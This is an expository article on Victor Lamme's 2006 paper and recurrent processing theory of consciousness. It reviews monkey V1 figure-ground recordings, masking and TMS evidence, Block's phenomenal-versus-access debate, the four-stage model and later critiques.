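# Victor Lamme's 2006 paper "Towards a true neural stance on consciousness" and recurrent processing theory

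## What was known about vision and consciousness before 2006

Recurrent processing theory is a neuroscientific account of why some brain activity comes with conscious experience and some does not. According to the theory, sensory signals become conscious when neurons exchange them in both directions, while signals that only travel forward through the brain stay unconscious, however far they get. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, built the theory largely on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, published in November 2006, he argued that brain measurements should carry as much weight as a person's own report in determining what that person experiences.

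By 2006, many researchers were looking for the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a conscious experience and is sufficient for it. The neuroscientist Christof Koch defined it as the smallest sufficient set of neural events, which rules out "the whole brain" as an answer. In a typical experiment, researchers show the same picture under two conditions, one in which participants say they see it and one in which they say they do not, and compare the brain activity. This method relies on participants' reports, so if people sometimes experience things they cannot report, the comparison finds the neural basis of reporting as well as that of seeing.

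### Experience and access

Someone reading in a kitchen may notice the hum of the refrigerator only when it stops. The reader may have been hearing it all along, in the sense that the kitchen would have sounded different without it. Whether they were is a question about phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to see, hear or feel something. Access is the availability of information for reasoning, memory, action and report, and the reader made no use of the hum before it stopped.

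In *Two neural correlates of consciousness* (2004, printed February 2005), the philosopher Ned Block proposed that phenomenal consciousness and access have different neural correlates. His main example was the experience of motion, which is likely based on activity in MT/V5, an area of visual cortex that responds to movement. Damage on both sides of the brain to a region that probably includes MT/V5 leaves people unable to see motion, and weak electrical stimulation of the area in monkeys shifts their judgements about which way dots are moving. For access, Block pointed to the frontal and parietal areas that visual areas activate. He was drawing on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is made available across the brain to the systems for memory, planning and speech.

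Block distinguished the core correlate of an experience, which makes it an experience of motion rather than, say, a face, from the total correlate, which includes everything else the brain has to be doing for the experience to occur. He did not think an isolated piece of visual cortex could produce experience, but he suggested that the areas responsible for access might fall outside even the total correlate. The evidence for that was thin. In one series of experiments, researchers removed frontal, parietal and superior temporal areas from one hemisphere of monkeys' brains and cut off visual input to the other. The animals stopped responding to what was in front of them, but if the emotional system in the damaged hemisphere was intact, they still moved their eyes and head as if looking around. Such movements are weak evidence of experience, because people with damage to V1, the primary visual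 cortex, can point at things they deny seeing.

### The feedforward sweep and recurrent processing

Signals from the retina travel to V1, the first cortical area to receive most of them, and then through a series of higher areas. Each V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field. In *Integration*, part of a later essay, Lamme put the typical size at about one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

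The feedforward sweep is the first fast pass of visual signals from lower to higher areas, before any signals return. According to Lamme's 2006 article, the sweep takes about 10 milliseconds (ms) per level. Within 100 to 150 ms, the whole brain has information about the new image, and the brain is already preparing possible movements. From their first impulses, neurons respond selectively to motion, depth, colour or shape, and some to faces. The sweep can therefore sort an image into a category and prepare a response to it, as long as the brain already has neurons tuned to the right combination of features.

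Recurrent processing is the two-way exchange of signals that follows. It uses feedback connections, which run from higher areas to lower ones, and horizontal connections, which link neurons within an area. Feedback from one level to the level below can start within about 10 ms, so the exchange begins in the lowest areas while the sweep is still moving up to higher ones. A V1 neuron's activity then depends on the rest of the scene as well as on its own patch. This lets the brain group features into objects, even when it has no neurons dedicated to detecting that particular arrangement. For example, it can assign some line segments to a square and others to the surface behind it. If the exchange extends to the frontoparietal network, the frontal and parietal areas involved in attention, working memory and control, the viewer's current task can also change how visual neurons respond.

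### Evidence that seeing requires recurrence

Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques. The monkeys viewed a screen of short line segments or moving dots. In one square patch, the lines had a different orientation or the dots moved in a different direction, so the patch stood out as a figure, and the monkeys had learned to move their eyes to it. A V1 neuron's receptive field covers only a few of these elements. The same elements can be in the figure on one trial and in the background on another, so any difference in the neuron's response between those trials must come from outside its receptive field.

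Almost every cell responded more strongly to elements of the figure. The extra response began 30 to 40 ms after the cell first responded, so the first impulses carried only local information and the later ones reflected the layout of the scene. The enhancement held across the whole figure but disappeared when the receptive field lay outside it, even close to the border. In his 1995 paper, Lamme interpreted this difference as a sign that the cells were doing more than detecting edges.

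A delay does not prove feedback, since signals moving sideways within V1 also take time, but lesions can help tell the two apart. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, a later review of this work, reports that the same V1 neurons became tuned to line orientation about 40 ms after the image appeared, to the borders of the square at about 80 ms, and to the square as a figure at about 120 ms. When the experimenters removed visual areas beyond V1, the figure signal disappeared but the tuning to orientation and borders remained.

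Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, connected the late signal with consciousness by recording from V1 in monkeys first awake and then under anaesthesia. They kept the stimulus inside the receptive field identical and varied only whether it belonged to figure or ground. Anaesthesia suppressed the figure-ground signal but left the neurons' basic tuning unaffected. This suggests a link between the signal and consciousness, but anaesthetics have many effects besides removing consciousness. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches*, a much later study, notes that the 1998 experiment used isoflurane, which in rodents affects signals travelling up and down the cortical hierarchy differently. The monkeys in that later study received only a painkiller that left them conscious, and neurons in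 V4, a higher visual area, showed a weak figure-ground signal. Other recordings have found some responses to texture contrast even under anaesthesia, so the suppression is probably not total.

A cleaner comparison is between trials on which an awake animal detects a picture and trials on which it misses the same picture. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, Supèr and colleagues (2001) found that when monkeys failed to detect an easily visible stimulus, the part of the V1 response after 100 ms was selectively suppressed.

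Masking makes a brief image invisible by showing another image just after it. Lamme and colleagues reported in 2002 that a mask interrupts figure-ground signals in V1. More important for the theory, Lamme's 2006 summary of the masking literature notes that images people or monkeys cannot detect still activate neurons in V1, high-level visual cortex, the frontal eye fields and even motor cortex, though only for about as long as the image is on the screen. The feedforward sweep reaches almost everywhere, but the delayed signals are missing and the image is not seen. Lamme listed another possible explanation as an open question. Masking also shortens the activity of high-level neurons, and for masked faces the duration of that activity closely tracks visibility. Visibility may therefore depend on how long the activity lasts, and recurrence may just be the usual way of prolonging it.

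Recordings can show only that the late signal accompanies seeing. Transcranial magnetic stimulation lets experimenters intervene by disturbing the cortex with a brief magnetic pulse over the scalp. A pulse over visual cortex can also produce a phosphene, a flash of light with no external cause, which is stationary if the pulse is over V1 and moves if it is over MT/V5. In a 2001 experiment that Block describes, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh aimed the pulses so that the two kinds of phosphene overlapped in the visual field. When the V1 pulse came 5 to 45 ms after the MT/V5 pulse, all the subjects said that their phosphenes were mostly stationary. That interval fits the time a signal needs to return from MT/V5 to V1. The natural explanation is that the V1 pulse disrupted the returning signal, and that activity in MT/V5 does not give an experience of motion without that signal.

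Pulses have similar effects on awareness of phosphenes and ordinary images. Lamme notes that a pulse over V1, at the back of the head, disrupts awareness of an image if it comes about 100 ms after the image appears. Pulses over higher areas disrupt awareness at shorter delays. If V1 only passed signals forward, pulses over V1 should work at shorter delays than pulses over higher areas.

### What Lamme concluded before 2006

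Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, concluded, fairly cautiously, that the feedforward sweep is "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness" and that in many cases recurrent processing is necessary before a stimulus can enter consciousness. The experiments described above all bear on whether recurrence is necessary for seeing. None of them shows that it is sufficient, which Lamme went on to argue in 2006.

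Many researchers treated awareness and attention as the same thing. Lamme (2003), in *Why visual attention and awareness are different*, used psychological and neurobiological arguments to define them separately, and suggested that awareness has more in common with memory than with attention. Lamme wrote that attentional selection "determines whether we go from phenomenal to access awareness" (quoted by the philosopher Ian Phillips in *Attention and iconic memory*). On this view, we are conscious of more than we attend to, and attention acts after experience, selecting which part of it we can hold on to and report. Lamme (2004), in *Separate neural definitions of visual consciousness and visual attention*, made the same argument and called it a case for phenomenal awareness.

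### The dispute over unreported experience

Block had reached a similar position, and thought experiments could support it. Visual representations compete for the global workspace, and only the winner enters it. A loop between MT/V5 and V1 might be enough for an experience of motion even if it loses that competition and the person never reports motion.

Block's best neural evidence came from further results in the monkey experiments of Supèr and colleagues. Whether an animal reports a target depends on the strength of its visual signal and on its criterion, the amount of evidence it requires before responding. Experimenters can shift the criterion by changing the share of catch trials, which have no target. With an obvious target and few catch trials, the late V1 signal matched the monkey's response almost perfectly. When the share of catch trials rose to 50 per cent, the signal was on average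 as strong when the monkey did not look at the target as when it did. The same happened with 20 per cent catch trials when the line segments shrank from 16 pixels to 4. The late signal therefore reflects a stage between the stimulus and the decision to respond. Block found it plausible that this stage is, or at least indicates, the experience of seeing the target. The data are equally compatible with a stage that the monkey does not experience.

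In May 2006, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues took the opposite side in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, defending a neural version of global workspace theory. On their account, a stimulus becomes conscious when activity spreads from sensory areas to the frontoparietal network and the two start to sustain each other over long-distance connections. The brain can then hold the information for much longer than the stimulus lasted and send it to many other systems. In their computer simulations, activity slightly above a sharp threshold grew into a brain-wide state, while activity slightly below it died out.

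Dehaene and colleagues named two kinds of stimuli that fall short of that state. Subliminal stimuli, such as heavily masked words, are too weak to trigger it even when people attend to them. Preconscious stimuli are strong enough, but attention is occupied elsewhere. They activate visual areas intensely and set up local loops that last a few hundred milliseconds, and they could become conscious if attention turned to them in time. Preconscious stimuli include those missed in inattentional blindness, when people attending to something else fail to report a visible but unexpected object, even one shown for 700 ms at the centre of gaze. They also include those missed in the attentional blink, when spotting one target in a rapid stream makes people miss a second target shortly afterwards. In one attentional blink experiment, visual areas responded in essentially the same way to seen and missed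 words for up to about 180 ms after the word appeared. Yet people gave the missed words the lowest possible visibility rating, the same rating they gave when there was no word.

The two camps agreed about most of the physiology. Dehaene and colleagues said that their taxonomy was consistent with Lamme's picture of recurrent interactions building up first within the visual system and then more widely. For them, the one important disagreement was whether the local, preconscious stage involves any experience. They suspected that belief in such experience rests on an intuition that we see more than we can report. For example, people who glimpse an array of letters say they saw all of it, although they can name only some of the letters. But people are also confident that they see a whole scene even when they miss large changes in it. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that the feeling of richness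 is an illusion, which arises because we can look at any detail as soon as we want it and so suppose that we were seeing it all along.

They did not claim to have shown that people have no experience of preconscious stimuli. In their view, whether people have an experience in that state which they cannot report was not, "at this stage", a "scientifically addressable question". The following month the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held a symposium on recurrent processing, with Walsh, Lamme, Block and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau as speakers. The conference booklet (ASSC, 2006) lists Lamme's talk as "Solving the Mind-Brain relation for conscious vision" and Block's as "The NCC: A Mistaken Methodology".

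## The argument of the 2006 paper

Dehaene and colleagues had set aside the question of unreported experience because they thought science could not yet address it. Lamme, whose paper appeared online in September 2006, thought the question looked unanswerable only because researchers treated behaviour and introspection as the gold standard and fitted brain measurements to them. He proposed giving brain measurements equal weight, and began with patients whose behaviour provides contradictory evidence about what they experience.

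### Which behaviour counts

In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Information about an object in the left half of the visual field then reaches only the right hemisphere, which usually cannot produce speech, and the patient says that nothing was there. Yet many patients can draw the object, pick it out of a row or match it to a word, provided they use the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

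Anyone who accepts the spoken denial will conclude that the right hemisphere plays no part in visual experience. But it is odd to suppose that someone can draw an object without seeing it, and a hemisphere that cannot talk might still have experiences. Lamme pointed out that the experiments themselves support neither conclusion. The choice depends on what one already believes about language and consciousness. Researchers have to decide which behaviour counts as evidence of experience, and whichever they choose, they risk confusing experience with the abilities that the behaviour requires.

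Lamme asked a group of cognitive psychologists to rank kinds of behaviour by how strongly each indicates conscious experience. The difficulty was where to draw the line between conscious and unconscious behaviour in the middle of the ranking, because researchers draw it in different places for different patients. When people with V1 damage point at things they deny seeing (blindsight), or people with visual agnosia pick up objects they cannot recognise, researchers call the behaviour unconscious. But when people with neglect, which follows damage around the parietal cortex, fail to look at or handle objects on one side, researchers have taken that failure as a sign that the objects do not reach consciousness. As a result, studies of agnosia suggest that experience depends on the ventral stream, the visual areas that identify objects, while studies of neglect suggest that it depends on the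 frontoparietal network.

### Losses of experience and failures of report

Lamme sorted the main conditions and techniques into those in which he thought experience itself was lost or altered and those in which the problem might lie in some ability needed to report it. The table gives the main examples.

| Condition | Behaviour taken as conscious | Behaviour taken as unconscious | What may be impaired |
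|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | Detecting a stimulus | Pointing, guessing, priming | Experience |
| Visual agnosia | Recognising objects | Locating and handling them | Experience |
| Masking | Detecting a stimulus | Priming, skin responses | Experience |
| Split brain | Speaking | Drawing, selecting, recognising | Language |
| Neglect | Selecting, drawing, handling | Priming | Attention |
| Change blindness | Detecting a change | A hunch that something changed | Attention |
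| Inattentional blindness | Detecting, remembering | Priming, grouping | Memory |
| Attentional blink | Detecting, identifying | Priming | Attention |

Priming occurs when one stimulus affects the response to a later one, and change blindness occurs when someone fails to notice a difference between two views of a scene. Lamme objected to the inconsistency of counting drawing and selecting as unconscious in split-brain patients but as conscious in patients with neglect.

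Lamme was reluctant to believe split-brain patients who say they see nothing, so he needed reasons to believe people with blindsight who say the same. First, people with blindsight never act spontaneously on unseen stimuli, even after extensive training, and show their abilities only when an experimenter forces them to guess. Lamme conceded that trained monkeys with similar damage do act spontaneously. Second, nothing an experimenter does can give a patient the same normal vision in the blind part of the visual field that they report in the intact part.

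In the attention cases, by contrast, people can still notice something important, such as their own name in a conversation they were ignoring. The information was available, but they were not using it. This contrast works less well for the split-brain patient, because no shift of attention will let the speaking hemisphere name an object on the left. That patient differs from someone with blindsight in how much the left hand can do.

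*The Crack of Dawn*, Lamme's 2015 essay, defends the use of masking more fully. He argued that the participant is attending to the right place and ready to press a button, so neither inattention nor forgetting can explain the failure to report. He added that cautious participants may say "not seen" even when they saw something. Experimenters therefore have to count how often people say "seen" when there is no target, and use that rate to separate what people can detect from their willingness to report it.

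### Recurrent signals without a report

Lamme distinguished three patterns of brain activity. In the first, only the feedforward sweep occurs, and the person has no experience. In the second, visual areas exchange signals with one another. In the third, the exchange extends to the frontoparietal network or to language areas, and the person has an experience they can report. Lamme labelled the second pattern with the question of whether recurrent processing between visual areas is sufficient for a conscious percept.

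Lamme himself described two findings of recurrent processing in people who reported nothing, which would seem to refute the idea that recurrent processing is consciousness.

One counterexample was the finding by Supèr and colleagues that, with frequent catch trials, the late V1 signal stayed strong even when monkeys failed to report the target. Lamme replied that the extra catch trials had changed the monkeys' decision criterion, and perhaps nothing else. Their failure to respond shows an absence of experience only if experience is the same as the outcome of the decision. This is a fair defence, and he later applied the same caution about reluctant participants to masking. The defence removes the counterexample, but it does not show that the monkeys saw the target.

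The other finding concerned inattentional blindness in people. In *The influence of inattention on the neural correlates of scene segmentation* (2006), Scholte, Witteveen and colleagues gave participants a task at the centre of their gaze while textures appeared on the screen, some containing regions that stood out from the rest. In one condition, the experimenters had not told participants about these regions, and participants remained blind to them for a long time. In the other, which had similar task demands, participants perceived the regions. The experimenters measured brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons and has much finer timing.

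In both conditions, textures with a distinct region evoked a different response than uniform textures did in V1, V2, V3 and V4, and in the MEG signal up to 240 ms. The experimenters found no sign that this difference depended on whether people noticed the regions. Responses differed between the two conditions only in V3a, another visual area, and at MEG sensors nearer the parietal cortex at around 400 ms. Scholte's doctoral thesis, *Scene segmentation* (2003), which Lamme co-supervised, already had a chapter on the same effect.

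The 2006 paper illustrates the finding with a modified version of this experiment. Participants watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels. Square figures occasionally appeared in the textured backgrounds around the letters. Afterwards, half of the participants said they had seen no squares. According to Lamme, recordings with fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG, which measures voltages at the scalp) showed that the unseen squares had still evoked recurrent interactions between several visual areas. People reported the squares only when the signals were more widespread, "possibly" involving the frontoparietal network.

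None of these methods measures feedback directly. Scholte and colleagues concluded that the brain segments a scene normally during inattention. Calling this recurrent processing assumes that the human signals have the same origin as the late figure signal in monkey V1. A later fMRI study, *Latent Memory of Unattended Stimuli Reactivated by Practice* (2014), gives the finding some support. Figures evoked a stronger signal in people who were not attending to them than in people who saw them masked. Within the inattentive group, however, the difference between displays with and without a figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Pitts, Martinez and Hillyard (2012), who ran their own inattentional blindness experiment, wrote that little was known about how the brain processes information in this state.

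Even if the unseen squares did evoke recurrent processing, it is unclear whether anyone experienced them, because the experimenters asked afterwards and the answers depend on memory. Lamme suggested that people may have been conscious of the squares at the time and then forgotten them, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe had called inattentional amnesia. As support, he cited change blindness experiments in which people could report unattended objects briefly, until a new scene appeared or they moved their eyes. These findings make rapid forgetting plausible, but they cannot show that the people who missed the squares had experienced and forgotten them.

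### Using neural evidence in the unclear cases

Lamme saw two ways to respond to these experiments. One was to treat the missing reports as evidence of missing experience. Recurrent processing would then be insufficient for experience, and attention, working memory and language would be part of what consciousness is. He objected that researchers might as well study those abilities and stop talking about consciousness, and that any line between conscious and unconscious abilities would be a matter of taste. The first objection need not trouble a global workspace theorist, because explaining consciousness in terms of attention and memory is still explaining it.

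The alternative is to treat experience as independent of the other abilities. Lamme cited experiments in which people attended, recognised objects, learned, processed the meanings of words and even reasoned without being able to report what they had recognised or learned. These results show that the abilities can operate without reportable experience. His view requires the reverse, that experience can occur without the abilities. This is hard to verify because even people who look inward to check whether they are having an experience use attention, memory or inner speech.

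Lamme proposed using brain measurements to help decide whether processing is conscious, but only where behaviour leaves the matter open. He saw no reason to doubt people who report a clearly visible event, or to look for hidden experience in blindsight or deep masking. Researchers can use these agreed cases to find the neural ingredient present only in conscious processing, then look for it in the disputed ones. He compared this to the way scientists classify dolphins as mammals and sodium as a metal despite appearances. The 2015 essay develops the dolphin example by comparing undisputed fish with undisputed mammals. The important differences are in breathing and reproduction, so it does not matter that dolphins swim.

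For consciousness, the agreed cases leave two candidates for the essential ingredient, recurrent processing and the frontoparietal network's participation in it. Both are present when someone reports an object, so Lamme needed further reasons for choosing recurrence, and he gave three.

Masked images can activate frontoparietal neurons without any conscious experience, so a signal does not become conscious simply by reaching those areas. But global workspace theory requires sensory and frontoparietal areas to sustain each other's activity, which is itself recurrent processing. Critics later objected that masking does not show that experience can occur without this widespread form of it.

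**Learning.** According to the Hebb rule, a connection between two neurons changes when both are active at the same time. Lamme argued that recurrent processing creates this condition and so triggers synaptic plasticity, the changes in connections that underlie learning and memory. Stimuli that evoke only a feedforward sweep would have no lasting effect. He saw no reason why the frontoparietal network should matter here, since neurons at the front of the head fire the same kind of impulses as those at the back. In a list of open questions, he also mentioned NMDA receptors, molecules at synapses that help sustain recurrent processing. He hoped that studying them and doing theoretical work on recurrence might help explain why recurrence gives rise to experience at all, and he cited a paper on the receptors' role in general anaesthesia.

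This is a good reason to think that recurrence marks an important boundary in how the brain works. It supports a claim about consciousness only if learning and experience go together, which is much less certain. As evidence of learning without attention, Lamme cited "Perceptual learning without perception", a 2001 paper by Takeo Watanabe and colleagues. Taken literally, the title describes learning without experiencing what is learned. Lamme also noted in his own table that masked stimuli prime later choices, so even stimuli that people do not experience have at least a brief after-effect.

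**Integration.** The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi had proposed that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information. On this theory, the capacity depends on forming a "complex", a set of elements that interact strongly and can enter a very large number of different states. The cortex and thalamus can form complexes, but the cerebellum and basal ganglia cannot. Consciousness depends on the interaction, and the regions involved determine only the kind of experience. Tononi also allowed for several complexes at once. Lamme suggested that during inattentional blindness one complex might represent the letters and another the unreported squares, in which case both would be conscious by definition.

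Tononi started from different premises and also put interaction at the centre of his theory, but that theory was itself a hypothesis. It also leaves open whether the visual areas that respond to the squares form their own complex while still connected to the rest of the cortex. The three arguments make recurrence a reasonable candidate for the essential ingredient, but none shows that local recurrent processing is sufficient for experience.

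### What a neural definition would offer

From these arguments Lamme concluded that recurrent processing is the key neural ingredient of consciousness, and that scientists could define consciousness as recurrent processing. If they found recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength" in a case of inattentional blindness, they could argue that the unreported object had the neural signature of conscious processing. He did not say how strong the interactions would have to be.

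Lamme acknowledged an obvious drawback of this definition. It allows conscious processing that neither behaviour nor introspection reveals, so a person could sincerely deny an experience they were having. He left open what such experiences would be like, and wondered whether they might be relevant to disputed phenomena such as speed-reading and recall under hypnosis. He weighed this drawback against four benefits.

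With this definition, researchers could identify what consciousness does. Because recurrent processing triggers plasticity, Lamme wrote, "we need consciousness to learn". Plasticity depends on particular synapses and receptors, so researchers could also study consciousness at the level of cells and molecules. He did not think this approach would by itself solve the hard problem, the question of why any physical process comes with experience, but he thought it more promising than looking for correlates.

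It would also separate consciousness from attention, working memory and report. Lamme had already defined attention neurally in *Why visual attention and awareness are different*. With the other abilities defined the same way, he could explain failures of report in split-brain patients, neglect and inattentional blindness as changes in something other than consciousness. But this explanation assumes that experience remains in those cases, so it cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

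The third benefit was a prediction about behaviour. The colour we see depends on more than the wavelength of the light that reaches the eye. A banana still looks yellow when a change of lighting alters the wavelengths it reflects. Lamme reasoned that if all recurrent processing involves both experience and plasticity, learning should depend on the colour of a stimulus rather than its wavelength, even when people cannot report what they have learned. An experimenter could expose people to unreported colours under one light and test them under another. Learning that depended on wavelength would count against the definition, but a dependence on colour would be harder to interpret, because the brain might correct for the lighting unconsciously.

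Finally, researchers could look for consciousness in those who cannot report it, including people in a coma or under anaesthesia, patients with locked-in syndrome, and animals. Lamme called neural measures "our only resort" in these cases. The results would be only as reliable as the definition of consciousness behind them, and researchers can check that definition against reports only in people who can report their experience.

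Lamme advocated the approach and did not claim that his own definition was ultimately correct. He named the proposals of Dehaene's group and of Francis Crick and Christof Koch as possible alternatives, and argued that researchers should compare such definitions on their scientific merits and on how well they deal with everything known about consciousness and cognition. He also outlined an experiment that could count against his definition, in which researchers would use magnetic pulses to interrupt feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective neurons in higher visual cortex. The results would help show whether prolonged activity in those neurons can sustain conscious experience without recurrence.

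## The four-stage model and the first objections, 2007 to 2012

In 2006 Lamme distinguished three patterns of brain activity and treated the middle one, in which recurrence stays within the visual areas, as an open question. He introduced numbered stages only in *How neuroscience will change our view on consciousness* (2010), which the journal *Cognitive Neuroscience* published with commentaries and his reply. By then he was arguing outright that we see more than we think we do.

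### Four stages from two questions

The model has four stages, which are the possible combinations of two distinctions. The processing of an image is either feedforward or recurrent, and it is either superficial, staying in sensory areas, or deep, reaching the frontoparietal network.

| Stage | Processing | How to produce it | Conscious, according to Lamme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superficial, feedforward | Masked and unattended | No |
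| 2 | Deep, feedforward | Masked and attended | No |
| 3 | Superficial, recurrent | Unmasked and unattended | Yes, without access |
| 4 | Deep, recurrent | Unmasked and attended | Yes, with access |

Stage 1 occurs, for example, when an experimenter flashes a picture of a snake to one side of a screen while the viewer counts letters in the middle, then immediately shows a mask. Neurons in the visual areas respond to the snake's edges and colours, but the letters take priority for deeper processing, and the mask prevents the exchange of signals from developing.

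In Stage 2, the viewer attends to the place where the snake appears, but the mask still follows. The sweep travels on to frontal and motor areas, and the snake may speed up or slow down a button press even though the viewer says nothing was there. This stage can involve areas that researchers usually associate with deliberate control. Simon van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues found that a masked signal to withhold a response could activate frontal areas involved in inhibition.

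Now the experimenter removes the mask and the viewer goes back to counting letters. The visual areas have time to exchange signals and separate the snake from the grass behind it, but the exchange does not spread to the frontoparietal network. If asked afterwards, the viewer may deny there was a snake. This is Stage 3, where Lamme placed inattentional blindness. He held that the viewer did see the snake. In Stage 4 there is no mask and the viewer attends to the snake, so the exchange becomes widespread and the viewer can report seeing the snake.

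In this scheme, attention determines how deep the processing goes, and consciousness is recurrence. Attention can therefore occur without consciousness, as in Stage 2, and consciousness without attention, as in Stage 3. This independence follows from the definitions rather than from any experiment. Someone who defines consciousness as deep recurrence can accept the same physiology and conclude that consciousness always requires attention. Dehaene and colleagues had done roughly that in 2006, when they called the conditions corresponding to Stages 1 and 2 subliminal, Stage 3 preconscious and only Stage 4 conscious.

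Lamme's later paper *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (2020) keeps four stages but calls them fully invisible, subjectively invisible, unattended and clearly visible. Three of these labels describe how visible the image is, but "unattended", the label for the disputed stage, describes only whether the viewer is attending to the image.

### Remembering more than one can report

Lamme needed evidence that people in Stage 3 have more than a few stray signals in the visual cortex, and he found it in experiments on memory. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people arrays of letters, for example three rows of four. They said they had seen all twelve letters, but they could name only about four. On other trials, a high, medium or low tone signaled which row to report just after the letters disappeared. People could then name about three of the four letters in that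 row. Since they did not know in advance which row to report, about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. Most of the advantage was gone if the tone came about a second late.

Sperling's effect might depend on a fading after-image. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) used a change detection task to look for a longer-lasting store. They showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then the rectangles again, sometimes with one turned to a new orientation. A line pointed to the rectangle that might have changed. When the line appeared only with the second display, people performed as if they had kept track of about four rectangles. When it appeared during the blank interval, even as late as 1.5 seconds after the first display, they performed as if they had kept track of six or seven.

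Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) separated three stores by varying when the cue appeared. A cue immediately after the first display revealed a store with no measurable limit. This store seemed to depend on an after-image, and a flash of light after the display almost eliminated it. A cue one second later revealed a second store, which held at least twice as much as ordinary visual working memory and lasted about four seconds. Flashes of light did not affect it, but an irrelevant pattern in the same place erased it. When the cue came after the second display had appeared, it revealed only ordinary visual working memory, with its familiar limit of about four objects.

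Lamme identified the large, fragile store with Stage 3 and working memory with Stage 4. A cue moves an item from Stage 3 to Stage 4, and a new picture erases any items that have not moved. On this interpretation, people who miss a change did see the original object but lost it when the next picture arrived. Block notes that other laboratories have replicated the result from Lamme's group.

These experiments show that the brain briefly keeps more visual detail than people can report at once. They are less informative about the other cases in Stage 3. The participants knew the rectangles mattered and could spread their attention over all of them, whereas people in an inattentional blindness experiment do not expect the critical object.

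### Block's case for experience beyond access

In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block used the memory experiments to address what he called the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. The obvious way to find the neural basis of experience is to study people who are sure of what they see, identify what their brains have in common, and then look for it in people who report nothing. This is close to Lamme's procedure. But the clear cases also involve the machinery for access, so researchers must decide whether that machinery is part of the basis of experience, which is the question they wanted to answer.

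A patient known as G.K. shows why the question is hard. G.K. could identify a face on his left when it appeared alone, but when something also appeared on his right, he said he saw nothing on the left. Geraint Rees and colleagues found that the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, was almost as active when G.K. denied seeing the left-hand face as when he reported it. He may have had an experience he did not know about, or the experience may have required activity elsewhere in the brain that was missing. He would report no face in either case, so his report can't settle which explanation is right.

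Block first replaced reportability with cognitive accessibility. Someone with total paralysis and no language cannot report anything, but that is no reason to think their pain has gone. He also cited a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When Adrian Owen's team asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain responded like a healthy person's, and the response lasted 30 seconds, until they asked her to stop. She apparently used what she heard to carry out an instruction, even though she could not report an experience in the ordinary way.

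Block then asked whether accessibility is part of experience or only something experience depends on. The brain needs a blood supply to be conscious, but blood flow is not part of consciousness. Similarly, access might be causally necessary for experience without being part of it. Block believed that experience can occur without access, but in this article he mainly defended the weaker claim that access is not part of experience.

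Block's argument from memory relies on Sperling's and Landman's experiments, in which people say that they see all the items, and their performance with a cue shows that they had detailed information about nearly all of them. The global workspace holds only about four. Block concluded that phenomenal consciousness "overflows" access, meaning that people experience more items at once than the workspace can hold, even though a cue could have brought any particular letter into working memory.

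Block admitted that this is an inference to the best explanation. If experience depends on recurrent activity in visual areas and access depends on the frontoparietal network, then the larger capacity of the visual system explains why people seem to see more than they can name. Psychology and neuroscience would "mesh", and Block took that as a reason to accept the assumption behind the explanation.

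Critics could explain the same results without assuming unreported experience. In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), the psychologist Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people are conscious of a few letters and of the presence of others whose identities they do not know. On their account, the brain stores those identities unconsciously until a cue draws attention to one. They supported this with experiments in which people overestimated what they saw. When experimenters unexpectedly replaced some of the letters in a Sperling display with letter-like shapes, participants still said they had seen only letters. In a reading experiment, a computer replaced with Xs every word except the one the reader was looking at. Readers did not notice, although they noticed at once if the rest of the screen was empty.

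Several commentators on Block's article made the related point that a person can experience there being a ring of rectangles without experiencing which way each one points, and that this would be enough to justify saying "I saw them all". Block replied that he had already distinguished between generic and specific experience in the article. He thought the information people could use when cued was too specific for generic experience to explain. But the brain might hold specific information unconsciously, as Cohen and Dennett said, while the person experiences only the generic version.

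In *Perception and Iconic Memory*, Phillips offered another explanation of Sperling's findings. There is growing evidence that events just after a stimulus can alter how people experience it. The tone might therefore change which letters people see clearly, in which case they never have a detailed experience of all twelve at once. Phillips accepted that this cannot explain the results of Landman and Sligte, but argued that those results fail to establish overflow for other reasons. Block's explanation remains possible, but the memory experiments do not require it.

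### The commentaries on Lamme's model

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive scientist at Imperial College London, objected that widespread recurrence was still a candidate for the neural basis of consciousness. Comparing Stages 2 and 4 shows that deep processing without recurrence is not enough for consciousness. Because Stage 4 has both, the comparison does not show whether recurrence alone is enough. Only Stage 3 has recurrence without deep processing, and people give no report at that stage that could settle the question.

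Lamme's case for Stage 3 still rested on his 2006 arguments from learning and integration. Shanahan could accept those arguments and still hold that experience begins with widespread recurrence.

Shanahan added the case of a painkiller that changes only Stage 4. A patient who took it would say that the pain had gone, and would find none on paying close attention. The local recurrent processing would continue, so on Lamme's view the patient would still be in pain. Lamme can consistently say that the drug removes access to the pain but not the pain itself. This is less strange than it sounds, because a drug that only prevented memories from forming could leave a patient in agony during an operation and unable to report it afterwards. But that patient would have known about the pain at the time, whereas Shanahan's patient never would. Lamme's answer is consistent with his theory, but that doesn't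 make such a pain more believable, since it is hard to say what would be bad about a pain that nobody could notice or mind.

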